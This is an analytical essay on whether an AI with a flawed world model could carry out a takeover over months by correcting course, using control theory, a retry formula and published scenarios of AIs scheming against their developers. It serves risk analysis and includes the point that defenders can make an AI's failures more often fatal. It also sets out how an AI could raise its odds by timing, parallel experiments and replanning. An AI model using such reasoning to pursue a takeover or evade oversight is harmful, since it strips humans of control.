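# Mid-course correction in a single long AI takeover attempt

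## A takeover attempt as one long episode

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI takes control of the world, or of the institutions that run it, from humans. Conventional accounts describe AI systems that seize power quickly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reviews newer accounts, in which humans lose influence gradually and without any single decisive event. A deliberate attempt that lasts weeks or months falls between the two, and it has many steps, any of which may go wrong.

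People disagree about how good the plan for such an attempt would have to be. Nobody can predict in detail how companies, armies and governments would respond to something that has never happened. One side infers that the AI would need a plan that worked the first time, and finds it implausible that an AI with only a crude picture of the world would have one. The other side answers that the AI could start with a mediocre plan and correct it as results came in.

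### Steering with a bad chart

Suppose a ship has to cross 300 nautical miles of water with a chart that has the coastline roughly right but omits a current and puts some of the reefs in the wrong place. The chart is the navigator's *world model*, which means whatever an agent uses to predict what its actions will do. In *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, an essay on AI safety and scientific method, the term also covers scientific theories, which are best guesses about the universe that experiments then correct. An AI's world model includes whatever it has learned about people.

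An *open-loop plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance and carries out regardless of results. A navigator would be following one if they worked out every turn of the wheel in port, then steered from that list without looking outside. In *closed-loop control*, the agent chooses each action based on what it has observed so far, as a navigator does by taking a bearing every few hours and steering from the ship's current position. A navigator who drops the old course altogether and plots a new one from the latest position is *replanning*.

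In an invented example, the crossing takes 30 hours at 10 knots, and the missing current pushes the ship sideways at 1 knot. The open-loop navigator ends up 30 miles from the harbour. A navigator who takes a bearing every 3 hours finds the ship 3 miles off the line, steers back towards it while drifting another 3 miles, and arrives about 3 miles out. The chart is still wrong, and this navigator may never have realised that there is a current. But bearings don't help if the current carries the ship onto a misplaced reef two hours out of port, before the first bearing. Unlike the drift, which was recoverable, striking the reef is a *fatal failure*, meaning one that ends the voyage.

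The crossing as a whole is one *episode*, a run from start to finish with no reset. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, often over a very large number of episodes that each start afresh. Our navigator gets ten bearings and one crossing. *Rehearsal* is practice before the episode: having sailed this route last year, or a similar coast, or a simulator. A *campaign* is one takeover attempt that stretches over weeks or months and consists of many steps. However many corrections it contains, a campaign is a single episode. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, insists on this in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where he calls a project one-shot even if many of the errors inside it are survivable.)

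Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a lack of feedback during an attempt with the lack of a second attempt. Critics of the "one try" framing have complained that it slides from "you cannot retry if you fail" to "you cannot experiment", and that the argument depends mostly on this slide. Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, also finds the meaning and scope of a first critical try slippery. His essay is about people having to make a dangerous AI safe before they have seen one fail, but the same ambiguity applies to the AI's own takeover attempt.

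### Millennia of cheap tries

Humans are a precedent for taking over a planet with a poor understanding of it. They had no theory of agriculture when they began to farm and no theory of metals when they began to smelt. Over thousands of years they tried many things, most of which failed, and copied neighbours whose attempts had gone better. A village whose harvest failed might starve, but the species survived, and there was no rival intelligence ready to stop all further attempts after the first bad year.

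The human record is good evidence that a crude world model is enough when combined with an enormous number of survivable failures. But an AI would get only one takeover attempt, or a few, because a failed attempt would forewarn humans and might get the AI switched off. The human record is therefore weak evidence that a crude world model would be enough for an AI.

Still, an AI would not start where the first farmers did, because it inherits the written results of their attempts and everyone's since. How far that inheritance goes is disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI has already absorbed most human knowledge, so further training on it will bring diminishing returns. It adds that gathering valuable new data takes embodied effort, which no independent AI can manage, however much computing power it has. The claim that an AI cannot gather such data seems too strong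 for one in the middle of a takeover campaign. That AI would be acting in the world, if only through computers and people, and its actions would produce the kind of data that the written record lacks. It is less clear whether the data would arrive soon enough to be useful.

### The argument in premises

The case for mid-course correction can be set out in six premises, with a note after each on whether people contest it.

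1. An AI that attempted a takeover would start with a flawed world model and would not have rehearsed the whole campaign. (Both sides of the dispute accept this.)
2. The attempt could extend over weeks or months and consist of many steps. (Contested: some doubt that an AI could afford to be slow.)
3. When a step went wrong, the AI could usually tell that it had, and roughly why, before other steps came to depend on it. (Contested.)
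4. Most failures along the way would be recoverable. (Contested, and probably the premise on which most depends.)
5. The AI would replan well enough to turn what it observed into a better next step, even on matters where its world model had been wrong. (Contested.)
6. Humans would not gain more from the extra time than the AI did. (Contested.)

A takeover therefore does not require a plan that works the first time, and an AI's having a crude world model does not by itself rule out a takeover. This removes one reason for thinking a takeover impossible, but does not show how likely one is.

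The common ground in the first premise does not depend on the AI being stupid. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of what might lie beyond human-level AI, lists incomplete knowledge and the limited precision of measurement as sources of fundamental limits on what anyone can predict or control. It also notes, in the other side's favor, that limits on computation are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing than those bounds would suggest.

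Supporters of the second premise need the campaign to be long, because a short one leaves no room for mid-course correction, but length also helps the humans trying to stop it. Carlsmith makes the related observation that when several AI systems seek power separately over a long period, humans have more time to notice and correct any one instance.

### Steps that need experiment

The best-developed objection comes from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *The bullseye framework* (2023), titotal argued that all plans for world domination will involve "incomputable" steps. titotal uses the word more loosely than computer scientists do, to mean any step that an AI could not get right within its first few tries by calculation, with little or no experiment.

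Some steps are incomputable because the calculation is too large. According to titotal, an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation, which governs how electrons behave, would need more units of memory than the universe has atoms, even for a very small system. Physicists use approximations instead, and nothing guarantees that a bigger computer or a cleverer approximation will make the answers as accurate as one wants. Other steps are incomputable because information is missing. One example from titotal is guessing someone's computer password on the first try from a log of their chats. If the log contains no trace of the password, more intelligence will not find it there. For the scientific problems at least, the solution is to try something, see how well it works and adjust.

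According to titotal, a takeover that needed experiments would take much longer, and bad luck could lead the AI into significant mistakes. Humans might also detect the attempt, especially if they were actively looking.

titotal concedes that an AI that could not calculate its way through might experiment its way through. The objection therefore defeats the open-loop plan but only slows the closed-loop one. One commenter asked what a few extra months would achieve, given that the monitoring titotal was relying on did not exist at the time. The answer depends on what humans do with those months.

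titotal has a second doubt, about the corrector itself. An AI can use experiments to repair its own flaws, but it makes the repairs with flawed equipment. A reasoner that is nearly certain the Earth is flat will meet contrary evidence with ever more elaborate conspiracy theories. (On the ship, this is the navigator who trusts the chart over the bearings.) The reply was that an AI does not have to be perfect, only better than humans at the things that count. That seems right as a general matter. It is less reassuring for the AI if its one stubborn error happens to concern something that counts.

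The longest exchange was about nanobots, hypothetical molecular machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky had described a superintelligence that, with little more than internet access, designs such machines and gets people to make the first parts. He offered this scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. A critic on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, answered that nobody could make nanobots on the first try. The critic argued that an AI might learn from much less data than a human needs, but it would still need some, and nobody yet has data on how these particular parts would behave. Someone would have to build prototypes and report in detail how they failed, which for now requires first-rate laboratories staffed by people.

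The critic also addressed the objection that engineers sometimes get a complicated machine right the first time. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board with a good chance that it will work, because the behaviour of its chips is already extremely predictable. Other people have done the rehearsal, one component at a time, but no such stock of components exists for nanomachines.

Some of those who replied defended the single shot. One said that the same style of argument would have led people in 2008 to declare protein folding beyond even a superintelligence, yet much weaker AI systems have since learned to predict how proteins fold. The defenders also said that a designer could use only the few parts that behave most predictably. The critic still disagreed, arguing that proteins are a much easier case than a wholly new kind of machine because they consist of a small set of well-understood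 building blocks, and that knowing a protein's shape doesn't establish what it does.

Another reply was that an AI has to succeed on its first attempt only if humans have already confined it so well that it gets just one, in which case they have most of what they wanted. Otherwise, the AI may need more trials, but it will be able to get them and will need far fewer than a human would. Machine learning already reduces the number of experiments that researchers run in pharmaceuticals and materials science. On this view, proving that one-shot nanobots are impossible would do little for anyone's survival. The critic's side answered that, in practice, a harder plan is easier to control, at least until AI safety research catches up.

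"Fewer trials" can mean less than it seems to. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a toy model to compare a superintelligent agent with an ordinary one on tasks where some hypotheses lead nowhere. On an easy task, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast, because even an agent acting at random soon found something productive to do. On a hard task, with 75% noise, the superintelligent agent was 7.5 times as fast. Its own time barely changed, from 12 steps to 13, but the ordinary agent slowed down because it wasted time on bad hypotheses.

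In this model, greater intelligence reduces the number of wasted trials but doesn't shorten the useful ones. The paper argues that each useful trial in the physical world has a minimum duration, because telling rival hypotheses apart takes an experiment under particular conditions, often with special apparatus. The simulation's multipliers should not be carried over to real campaigns, but the distinction between the number of trials and their duration should be. Thirteen hour-long trials fit into a day, while thirteen month-long trials take over a year, and many people may become curious about the activity in that time.

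### How much correction the published scenarios assume

Several published scenarios span months or years. The best known, AI 2027 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company named OpenBrain. In the darker of its two endings, nearly three years pass between the first AI that schemes against the company and the open takeover. The AIs make surprisingly few corrections. They mostly avoid mistakes by waiting, and because humans could still shut it down, one of them passes up a coup that might have worked.

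The one serious failure comes early, when researchers find signs that an AI called Agent-4 is working against them. Agent-4 survives because a committee votes six to four to keep using it. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts it down, so whether the AI recovers from this failure depends on what humans decide. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the setting by placing two rival companies only a month behind OpenBrain, which would presumably leave an AI much less time to wait out a setback.

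*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* involves far more experimentation. The safety researcher Clymer presents the story as a worst nightmare rather than a prediction. The AI's own campaign fills roughly the last ten months. The AI thinks far faster than any human, but it has to wait days for some test results, and these delays are its biggest bottleneck. It partly gets around them by running many tests in simulation, a sort of rehearsal mid-campaign, and by running thousands of real ones in parallel. A later step achieves less than the AI had hoped because officials become suspicious, and the AI moves on to the next step with what it has. Clymer expects some readers to object that the experiments would take too long, and asks them to remember that the author's imagination falls far short of a superintelligence's.

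## Many retries inside one attempt that cannot be repeated

The AI in Clymer's story can repeat a failed experiment in much the same conditions, but not a failed takeover, because the failure would forewarn humans.

### France's one try at the war

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published on 4 May 2026, is about aligning superintelligence, which means giving safe goals to an AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets one try, because a bad enough mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

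One of the essay's main examples is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes, a heavily forested region. They thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move troops into its path. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly, with aircraft protecting them from French bombers, and France fell.

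Yudkowsky then imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that France has only one try. The official argues that French and German soldiers will clash many times, and that France won't collapse when one Frenchman falls. The official also expects the invasion to be gradual, one battalion after another, so the French can learn as it goes. Yudkowsky calls this a *fallacy of composition*, which means inferring that a whole has some property because its parts have it. France could lose a clash and fight on, but it doesn't follow that France could lose the war and then fight it again. However much the French learned from the first battalion, they couldn't rebuild the Maginot Line before the next one arrived.

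The same goes for a company that makes athletic shoes. Its designers can make a bad shoe and then a better one, but at some point the investors run out of money or the key employees lose hope, and the founders can't launch the company again.

Yudkowsky's history is shakier than his logic. A commenter who had read military historians objected that France built the Maginot Line to push the Germans into Belgium, where the French army could meet them in one decisive battle, which French planners preferred to another four years in the trenches. The line worked as intended, but the French lost the battle. If this is right, France deliberately staked the war on a single engagement, and the case is more useful for thinking about campaigns because it shows that the planner partly decides how many failures a campaign can survive.

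A project that allows only one attempt can still be likely to succeed. Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that a sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker would not get to learn from the error. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. Yudkowsky's argument shows that being able to recover from failures in parts of a project doesn't mean being able to recover if the whole project fails, but it doesn't establish how likely the whole project is to fail.

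### Learning before the critical try

Much of the disagreement about one-shot projects is over practice beforehand. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that would kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), but he and other critics objected to concluding that people therefore cannot experiment. He expected people to learn a lot about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. For example, researchers already had toy models of alignment failures to study and unmet goals for understanding how AI systems work internally.

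Christiano did not expect experiments alone to solve alignment. Humans usually solve technical problems by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late. Christiano thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

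Carlsmith makes a similar reply and gives the moon landing as an example of something complex that people got right on the first try. They first worked in lower-stakes conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. It is less clear whether anyone can do this with AI. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". People can safely test an AI only in situations where it could not take over, but they need it to behave well in situations where it could. As AIs become more capable, fewer situations are safe for testing them. If the first move from safe tests to real situations went well, later ones would be easier, because people would have evidence that the method works and the AI could help with the problem.

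Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay argued at length about whether such replies misread it. One defender of the essay said the replies were like being asked whether a painter will sell enough paintings to cover the rent and answering that selling paintings brings in money. The researcher Sam Marks, whom the defender had accused of missing the point, then restated the optimistic case in terms of probability, arguing that each new level of AI capability carries some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe and that preparation with weaker AIs can substantially change that chance. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* does not rule this out or establish how large the change would be.

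Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project added that "first" comes in degrees. The first rocket to reach orbit encounters vacuum and weightlessness for the first time. A space capsule built exactly like ten others that have already taken astronauts to a space station and back is hardly a first try, even if the astronauts are new. An AI's takeover campaign would be close to the first rocket, because no AI would have carried one out before, but many of its steps might closely repeat things done before, as the eleventh capsule's flight does.

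### Does the AI have only one shot too?

Yudkowsky was writing about humans trying to align an AI. Applying his argument to the AI's own takeover attempt is an inference. One commenter on his essay asked whether the argument applies there too, and if so, whether the first takeover attempt would probably fail.

One answer was that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them often wins. Germany had one try at getting past the Maginot Line, just as France had one try at defending itself, and Germany succeeded. An army can fight badly and still win if its enemy fights worse, whereas a space probe has to survive radiation and vacuum regardless of how other probes perform. Another commenter added that a single contest between two intelligent players pushes the odds towards even, while a best-of-five match favours the stronger player. (A player who wins 60% of games wins about 68% of best-of-five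 matches.) So having only one try helps the AI if it is the weaker side but hurts it if it is the stronger side.

A more dismissive reply was that the AI would be so much more intelligent than its opponents that having one try wouldn't matter, any more than it matters to an adult playing chess against a baby. The original questioner objected that a player can rehearse chess entirely inside a computer, but nobody can do that with human society, which is full of poorly understood feedback. The first AI to attempt a takeover would also have no experimental data on how people respond to one, and it probably wouldn't be intelligent enough to predict their reactions perfectly. I find the questioner's argument stronger, at least for an AI with the crude world model we are considering here.

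Failure also has different consequences for the two sides. Humans have to defeat every takeover attempt, and one commenter doubted that defeating the first would do much to prevent later ones. For example, if people learned nothing from the failures, ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. But a later success would do little for the particular AI that failed. How final its failure is depends partly on what counts as the same AI. Carlsmith counts copies of an AI, and successors that it trains, as one agent if they work towards the same outcome in the world. Such an agent could lose some of its copies and continue its campaign.

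An AI can also decline to try. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that chooses between complying with humans and confronting them. The better choice for the AI depends partly on how likely humans are to shut it down and how much weight it gives to future rewards. Unlike France, which could not choose when Germany would invade, an AI that reasoned this way could delay its one try until the odds looked good, or until waiting looked worse than trying.

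Early on, humans have an advantage because they can recover from their mistakes as long as they can still stop the attempt, whereas one mistake by the AI may end its campaign. The structure of Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies to the AI too, because surviving a failed step doesn't give it a second campaign. That alone doesn't justify the same pessimism about the AI's chances, which depend on its opponents, its timing and how many of its failures would be fatal.

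### The fatal share

The *fatal share* is the fraction of failures that end the campaign. A hypothetical campaign illustrates its effect. The AI must pass 20 stages, and each try at a stage succeeds with probability *p*. A fraction *f* of the failures are fatal. After any other failure, the AI can retry the stage any number of times without penalty.

Suppose that *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1. Out of 100 tries at a stage, 80 succeed and 20 fail, and 2 of the 20 failures are fatal. The other 18 put the AI back where it was, so they delay the result without affecting it. What matters is whether a success or a fatal failure comes first, and successes outnumber fatal failures by 80 to 2. The AI therefore passes the stage with probability 80/82, or about 97.6%. In general:

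chance of passing a stage = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Craps players use the same reasoning. A player who needs a 4 before a 7 can ignore all other totals. Three of the 36 combinations of two dice make a 4 and six make a 7, so the player wins one time in three.

The AI has to pass all 20 stages, so its chance of completing the campaign is its chance of passing one stage raised to the 20th power. The results for several values of *p* and *f* are as follows.

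| Chance of success per try | Every failure fatal (no retries) | Half of failures fatal | 1 in 10 fatal | 1 in 100 fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 15% | 82% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 9% | 61% | 95% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 90% | 99% |

An AI that gets 80% of its tries right would almost certainly fail if it had no retries, but with the same world model it would almost certainly succeed if only 1 failure in 100 were fatal. If 1 failure in 10 were fatal, its chance of success would be 61%. An AI with a cruder world model, which gets only half of its tries right, would have a better chance, 82%, if 1 failure in 100 were fatal. That is also higher than the chance for an AI that gets 95% of its tries right when half of its failures are fatal.

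In this model, halving the fatal share helps the AI exactly as much as halving the odds of failure on each try. The coin-flipping AI with a fatal share of 1 in 100 does as well as an AI with no retries that gets 99% of its tries right. Anyone trying to stop a campaign can therefore gain as much by making the AI's failures fatal more often as by making its steps harder.

### Where the arithmetic is too kind or too harsh

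The coin-flipping AI's success depends heavily on free retries. It needs about 40 tries to get through 20 stages, and about half of them fail. The AI that gets 80% right needs about 24 or 25. If each try took a week, the coin-flipping AI would take nearly four months longer. If the AI gets at most three tries at each stage and the campaign ends when all three fail, the coin-flipping AI's chance of success drops from 82% to 6%. It then falls behind the better-informed AI, whose failures are deadlier but whose chance drops only from 61% to 54%. Retries can also use up money or trust that later stages need, so treating them as free makes the AI's chances look too good. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay preferred to talk about irreversibility because people can often try again but can't undo the effects of the last try.

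So does treating the opponent as passive, because people who notice a failure may make every later try harder.

The formula also leaves out failures that nobody notices. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe after an 11-month flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve, built up, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers couldn't correct the leak because they didn't know about it. With the Viking 1 lander, by contrast, a faulty update cut off the channel for making corrections. In the invented campaign, suppose that *p* is 0.8 and 1 failure in 100 is immediately fatal. If the AI also overlooks a tenth of the other failures, and each of those later proves fatal, its chance of success falls from 95% to 58%. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because some overlooked failures would do no harm, but it is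 too optimistic to assume that the AI notices every failure.

Treating the stages as independent usually errs in the other direction, by underestimating the AI's chance of success. An AI that understands people well will probably do well at every stage that involves them, and one that misunderstands them will do badly at all of those stages. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have a 95% chance of success per try throughout the campaign or a 65% chance throughout. The average is still 80%, but its chance of getting through with no retries rises from 1.2% to 18%, almost all of it from the cases where it understands people well. If it can retry after any failure that isn't fatal, and 1 in 10 failures is fatal, its chance rises only from 61% to 63%.

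Successive tries at the same stage may not be independent either. If an AI fails because of a mistaken belief and never corrects that belief, it will fail on every retry until one of the failures is fatal. If all its failures were like that, the AI with an 80% chance per try would be back to a 1.2% chance of overall success, however many retries it had.

An AI that learns from its failures would do better than the formula implies, but only up to a limit. The coin-flipping AI with a fatal share of 1 in 10 succeeds 15% of the time. If one failure at a stage taught it enough never to fail there again, its chance of success would rise to 36%. That is the highest it could reach by learning only from failures at the stage it was on, because its first try at each stage would still carry a 5% risk of ending the campaign. To do better, it would have to make its first tries less dangerous, or learn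 something at one stage that improved its first try at the next.

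## How feedback makes up for a wrong model

The retry formula takes the AI's chance of success on each try as given. It doesn't explain how an AI with a wrong world model could choose a good next step when it has to use that same model to choose. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired state, can explain this with one line of algebra.

### One wrong number

Let *x*(*t*) be how far a system is from where its controller wants it at step *t*, like a ship's distance from its planned line. In this invented example, the distance changes at each step by the rule

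*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

where *u*(*t*) is the controller's push and *a* is the factor by which the distance would grow without one. Suppose *a* is 1.5. A distance of 1 then grows 58-fold in ten steps if nobody intervenes. The controller's world model contains an estimate of *a*, written *â*, and the estimate is 1.2, which is too low. The controller pushes back with *u* = −*â* · *x*. If the estimate were right, this push would bring the distance to zero in one step.

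Putting the push into the rule gives *x*(*t* + 1) = (*a* − *â*) · *x*(*t*), so the distance shrinks to 0.3 of its previous value at each step. After ten steps, it is about six millionths of its starting value. An open-loop planner with the same model would instead plan one push of −1.2 and no more, because its model predicts that the system will then stay at zero. The push actually leaves a distance of 0.3, which grows by half at every step and reaches about 11.5 by the tenth.

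The closed-loop controller never corrects its value of *a* to 1.5. Every push is a fifth too weak, but each is proportional to the remaining distance, so the errors shrink as the distance does. The controller only has to measure how far off it is, whereas the case for mid-course correction rested on the assumption that an AI could tell roughly why a step had gone wrong.

If *a* is 2.5 and the estimate is still 1.2, the distance grows by a factor of 1.3 at each step. Feedback reduces the growth over ten steps from about 9,500-fold to about 14-fold but does not stop it. The controller succeeds only if *a* and *â* differ by less than 1, which for this estimate means a true value between 0.2 and 2.2. Outside that range, a controller can do more harm than no control at all. If *a* were 0.1, the distance would shrink by itself, but this controller would overcorrect, and each swing would be 10%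 larger than the last.

Leaving something out of the model altogether can be less serious. Suppose that *a* is 1.5 again, and that something the model omits pushes the system by 1 at every step, as the unknown current pushed the ship. The distance then settles at about 1.4, and the controller never gets rid of it. If *a* were 2.1, close to the edge of the bound, the same push would leave a distance of 10.

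The size of the bound depends on how often the controller looks. With *a* at 1.5, a controller that looks at every second step shrinks the distance to 0.45 of its value between one look and the next. One that looks at every third step shrinks it to 0.68. One that looks at every fourth step lets it grow by about 1%, and so fails with a model that was good enough for frequent looks. What a campaign needs, therefore, is not a large number of corrections in total but corrections that come faster than the trouble compounds. (Results that arrive late, and pushes that are too weak to matter, cause further problems that come up later.)

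A cleverer controller would revise its estimate when its pushes kept falling short, but even then it would have limits. Guo (2003), a survey of the mathematics of feedback, distinguishes what a controller knows beforehand from what it learns from the system's behaviour, and only the new information lets feedback reduce uncertainty. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied a system in which the next state is *f*(*y*) plus the controller's push plus some bounded noise. The current state is *y*, and *f* is a completely unknown function rather than a known rule with one unknown number in it.

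Some feedback rule can keep this system under control if and only if a measure of the steepness of *f* is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. The steepness is roughly how many times further apart two starting points can be after one step. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) stresses that this limit applies to all feedback laws. A more intelligent controller would therefore face it too.

But the limit applies per step, so an agent that can observe and act more often has an easier problem. If differences grew steadily by a factor of 9 a week, an agent that acted weekly would be far above the limit, while one that acted daily would face a factor of about 1.4, well below it. Nobody can say what the steepness of a human society is, and the theorem covers only a single quantity that the controller can change by any amount. The number 2.91 therefore shouldn't be applied to takeover campaigns, but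 feedback still has a limit there, and acting faster makes it easier to stay below it.

### Predict, act once, look again

The controller in the example plans only one step ahead. Most tasks require planning further ahead, and the standard way to combine this with feedback is *model predictive control*, which works as follows.

1. Observe the current state.
2. Use the world model to predict what would follow from each of many possible sequences of actions, up to a fixed number of steps ahead.
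3. Choose the sequence with the best predicted outcome.
4. Carry out only its first action.
5. Observe the result and plan again from there.

The agent works out a long sequence of actions to make sure that the first one leads toward its goal. It then discards nearly all of the sequence, because it will have better information by the time the later actions fall due.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, worked out how much wrong predictions cost such a controller. Their yardstick is *dynamic regret*, which is the controller's total cost minus the cost of the best course that someone with perfect knowledge of the future could have taken. Suppose a task lasts *T* steps and the controller looks *k* steps ahead. Let *P*(0) be the total squared error in its predictions about the present step, *P*(1) the total for predictions one step ahead, and so on.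 For several classes of system, the regret is at most a constant times

√(*T* · *S* + *λ*²ᵏ · *T*²) + *S*, where *S* = *P*(0) + *λP*(1) + *λ*²*P*(2) + … + *λ*ᵏ⁻¹*P*(*k* − 1)

The number *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the system. Each further step into the future multiplies the weight of an error by *λ*. If *λ* were 0.5, an error about what happens five steps from now would count for 1/32 as much as an error about the present step, because the controller will have replanned several times by then. This is probably the best formal support for the idea that a crude world model can be enough. An agent that is accurate about next week loses little performance by being vague about next year. The term with *λ*²ᵏ is the performance lost by looking only *k* steps ahead, and it shrinks quickly as *k* grows.

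The conditions match those of the one-number example. If the only errors are about outside disturbances, the theorem holds however large they are. Errors about how the system responds to the controller's actions have to be small enough, and Lin and colleagues note that a controller with arbitrarily bad predictions of this sort cannot even keep the system stable. In more complicated systems, the guarantee also holds only in a neighbourhood of the best course. The proof relies on the fact that a controller near the best course takes nearly the right actions, which keep it near that course. The theorem does not guarantee that a controller knocked out of the neighbourhood will return.

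Experiments with learned world models show that replanning can make up for some of a model's errors. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, took two published models, ran the action sequences that their planners had considered, and compared the sequences each model ranked highest with what actually happened. The top-ranked sequences often did poorly. In a task where a ball has to reach a marked spot in a maze, one model's top choice after an extensive search was no more likely to succeed than a random pick from the final candidates. Even so, replanning raised that model's success from 77% with a single plan to 91%. A planner that searched briefly but replanned succeeded 90% of the time, so in the maze replanning helped more than a longer search.

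Replanning helped the same model less when it had to push a block into position. After an extensive search, a single plan succeeded 67% of the time, and replanning raised this only to 68%. With a brief search, replanning nearly tripled the success rate, but only from 12.5% to 36%. One of Zhang and Li's checks suggests why. When they let the planner score real outcomes instead of predicted ones, its choices in the maze became nearly perfect, but its choices with the block hardly improved. The errors in the maze came mostly from wrong predictions, which observation corrects. With the block, the planner mostly misjudged which outcomes were close to success, and more observation doesn't correct that.

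Feedback also has to come from the results of the agent's actions, not from its own record of them. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a system in which a planner requests actions one at a time and a second component generates video of them. The planner completed 15% of tasks when it could see only the list of actions it had requested, and 33% when it could also see the video. An AI that worked through people would face the same gap between what it asked for and what they did.

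### The price of an old plan

Replanning at every step takes a lot of computation, and in a human setting it would also confuse everyone who was following the last plan. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, asked how long an agent can safely keep to an old plan. If it replans only every *m* steps, their bound on its regret contains the term

*m* · (*L*⁽ᵐ⁾)² · *E*

where *E* is the accumulated prediction error and *L*⁽ᵐ⁾ is the most that the system can amplify an error over a stretch of up to *m* steps. If a single step can multiply an error by *L*, then *m* steps can multiply it by as much as *L* to the power *m*. The penalty for following a stale plan can therefore grow exponentially with the time since the agent last replanned. For example, if *L* is 1.5, replanning every fourth step instead of every step makes this term about 46 times as large, before counting any increase in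 *E*. This is a ceiling and not a forecast. Where a system damps errors, an old plan stays good for longer.

A system's sensitivity can change within a single task. When a robot opens a door, a small movement near the hinge swings the door a long way, while the same movement further out does little. Under the *AdaReP* method, the robot compares what it sees with what its plan predicted and replans when the gap exceeds a tolerance. The tolerance shrinks when the gap has been growing or when small actions have been having large effects. On a real robot arm, the method succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, against 34 of 50 for replanning at every step, and it consulted the world model over 80% less often. An agent apparently doesn't have to reconsider its plan constantly if it can recognise when a small error would matter. As before, the bound assumes errors small enough to keep the agent near the best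 course.

A new plan isn't always better than the old one, even when it starts from an accurate observation. *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (2026) reports simulated missions in which an underwater vehicle replanned from its measured position. The vehicle most needed a correction when it had drifted into a situation unlike those its model had learned from, but the model was also least accurate there and could wrongly predict that the goal was nearly reached. The designers therefore made the vehicle reject any new plan that suddenly cut the remaining time to less than half of the original total. On the hardest mission, the vehicle always reached its goal with this check and only 10% of the time without it.

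*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) found that replanning helped less than one might expect in robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. Goyal slightly altered one action at many points in twelve simulated tasks and measured whether the resulting error grew or shrank. Most of the measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank when the robot continued without replanning, and replanning rarely turned a growing error into one that clearly shrank. This is probably because demonstrations show what the expert did in the situations the expert reached, and contain little about what to do after drifting into other situations.

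This experiment shows that seeing an error and knowing what to do about it are separate abilities, which bears on the premise that an AI would replan well even where its world model had been wrong. The controller in the one-number example has a built-in rule to push against the deviation. An imitator has no such rule unless its training supplied one, and Goyal recommends training for recovery explicitly. The robots in this experiment did not reason about their mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that does.

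### The right position and the wrong route

A navigator can find the ship's position by taking bearings and still not know whether the inlet ahead leads to the harbour. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) separates these two problems more cleanly than most papers do.

The experiment used a simulated robot arm and sixteen tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning a dial, with twenty attempts at each. An expert needs between 16 and 53 steps for these tasks. The planner had a learned world model and a picture of the finished task. It predicted the results of many action sequences and favored those that came closest to the picture. In the "pure imagination" condition, the planner received only the starting position and afterwards relied on its own predictions. With feedback, it observed the real outcome after every step and replanned.

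| What the planner imagined and aimed at | Success without feedback | Success with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps ahead, aiming at the finished task | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps ahead, aiming at the finished task | 36% | 52% |
| 5 steps ahead, aiming at expert subgoals 5 steps away | not in this comparison | 76% |

Feedback alone added only 7 percentage points when the planner looked five steps ahead. Looking as far as the goal helped more. The thirty-step planner in the table used six times as much computation, but a version limited to the five-step planner's computation still reached 47%. Feedback also added more, 16 points, when the planner looked further ahead.

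The largest gain came from subgoals, which were pictures of where an expert was a few steps later in the same task. The planner still needed a trained world model. In an earlier, smaller comparison, a planner with the same kind of subgoals but an untrained model succeeded less than 1% of the time. But with nearby targets, a planner can complete a long task even if its model is reliable for only a few steps.

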